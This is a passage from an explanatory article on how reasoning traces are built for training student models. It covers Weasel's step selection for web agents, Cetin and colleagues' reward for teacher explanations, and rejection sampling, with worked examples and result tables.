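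Suppose Weasel has to choose two of three steps in a recording of someone buying a kettle. In this example, with invented numbers, the search page and a reloaded copy of it each have a relevance of 0.8, and the checkout page has 0.6. The two search pages differ by 0.1, and each differs from the checkout page by 0.5. The two search pages together score 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7, while a search page and the checkout page score 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.9, so Weasel picks the second pair. For longer selections, it starts with the best pair and keeps adding the step that raises the total most.

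Another model wrote the reasoning that comes with the recordings. For student models that already reason at length, such as Qwen3-8B, Weasel replaces it with reasoning written by the student. The student receives the goal, history, page and recorded action, and writes a plausible reason for the action. A click on "Add to basket" might be due to a kettle's price, its reviews or its place at the top of the list, and the recording doesn't show which.

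The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed tasks on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites it hadn't trained on. Each trained version used 10,000 steps.

| Steps | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16.4% |
| Random | Original | 16.5% |
| Random | Rebuilt | 18.2% |
| Selected by Weasel | Original | 17.0% |
| Selected by Weasel | Rebuilt | 21.2% |

Rebuilding the reasons added 1.7 points (about three tasks) with random steps and 4.2 points (about seven tasks) with selected ones. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues attribute this to the rebuilt reasons sounding like the student's own reasoning, which could be so even if the reasons were false. In a separate test of the objective with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selecting for relevance alone gave 10.9%, for difference alone 7.9%, and for both 14.5%.

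The recorded action also affects the student's input. To save computation, Weasel cuts each training page down to the part around the element the expert used. When the trained model is used, nobody knows that element in advance. When the researchers trimmed the full set of 52,000 steps this way, Qwen3-8B's success on MiniWob, a collection of short web tasks, fell from 59.4% to 40.3%. This difference between training and use may be one reason, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved slightly with the same trimming.

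### Does the explanation help a student?

Instead of comparing a trace with a record, Cetin and colleagues test its effect on a student model that hasn't seen the answer. As described earlier, they reward a teacher for explanations that lead to the solution through steps the student could have expected. The full reward also counts the worst token in each part, with a small weight α:

helpfulness = average log-probability of the solution's tokens for the student, given Q and R + α × the lowest of these log-probabilities

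unnaturalness = average KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions of R + α × the largest such divergence

reward = helpfulness − λ × unnaturalness

Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01. The α terms prevent a long, otherwise easy explanation from masking one baffling step. Without them, the teacher's explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's traces, and the average score of students trained on them fell from 49.5 to 47.4.

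Here is how the reward might rank three explanations of the triangle problem, with invented numbers and without the small α terms:

| Explanation | Helpfulness | Unnaturalness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation with Pythagoras | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| "Find the missing side and add everything up" | −1.20 | 0.02 | −1.26 |
| "The three sides have to add up to 30" | −0.02 | 1.50 | −4.52 |

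The derivation scores highest because it is both natural and helpful. But the trace that calculates the area could also score well, because the reward doesn't depend on whether its method is right.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model. Cetin and colleagues compared its explanations with R1 traces for the same 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, which another group had cleaned up. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond.

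| Student | Cleaned R1 traces | Teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 71.5 | 73.2 |

To test the reward, Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally scored higher, with a correlation of over 0.89.

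The method still depends partly on R1, because both the teacher and the student that judged it were first trained on cleaned R1 traces. An explanation can therefore count as natural partly because it sounds like R1. In a published example about double-sided printing, the teacher's explanation matches R1's trace almost word for word. The teacher may have memorised that trace, or the figures may contain a mix-up.

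### Sampling until the answer is right

An alternative is to have the model write its reasoning before its answer and keep only the traces that reach the known answer, as STaR does before it uses hints.

The drawback is the cost on hard problems. At 6,000 tokens per attempt, about the length of R1's traces, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts writes six million tokens on average for one usable trace. With only 64 attempts, the chance of getting even one correct trace is

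1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

Reinforcement learning on correct answers has the same difficulty. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so if all 64 attempts fail and get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A teacher that sees the solution avoids this because some of its 64 explanations will help the student more than others, so their rewards differ. Cetin and colleagues' teacher generated 128,000 explanations during training, in 125 steps of 1,024 each. The trained teacher then wrote only one explanation per problem to produce the data for the smaller students.

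They also compared the teacher with a model of the same size that had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. They used traces from each to prepare a fresh 7-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. The final average was 50.5 with the teacher's explanations, 38.6 with the solver's forward traces, and 40.8 with no preparation. Having GPT-4.1 mini clean up the forward traces raised their result to 43.9. This may understate what filtering can do, because the solver's dataset is listed at the full 17,000 examples, which suggests that traces with wrong answers were kept.

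If a model can't solve a problem, it has no successful attempt to record, so a trace that ends in the right answer has to come from another solver or be made up. A program can still confirm that 25 + 144 = 169, and a student's scores can show that the explanation is useful. Neither check establishes that whoever first wrote the answer "30 cm" squared 5 and 12. Only a record made while the problem was being solved could establish that, and only for the steps it contains.
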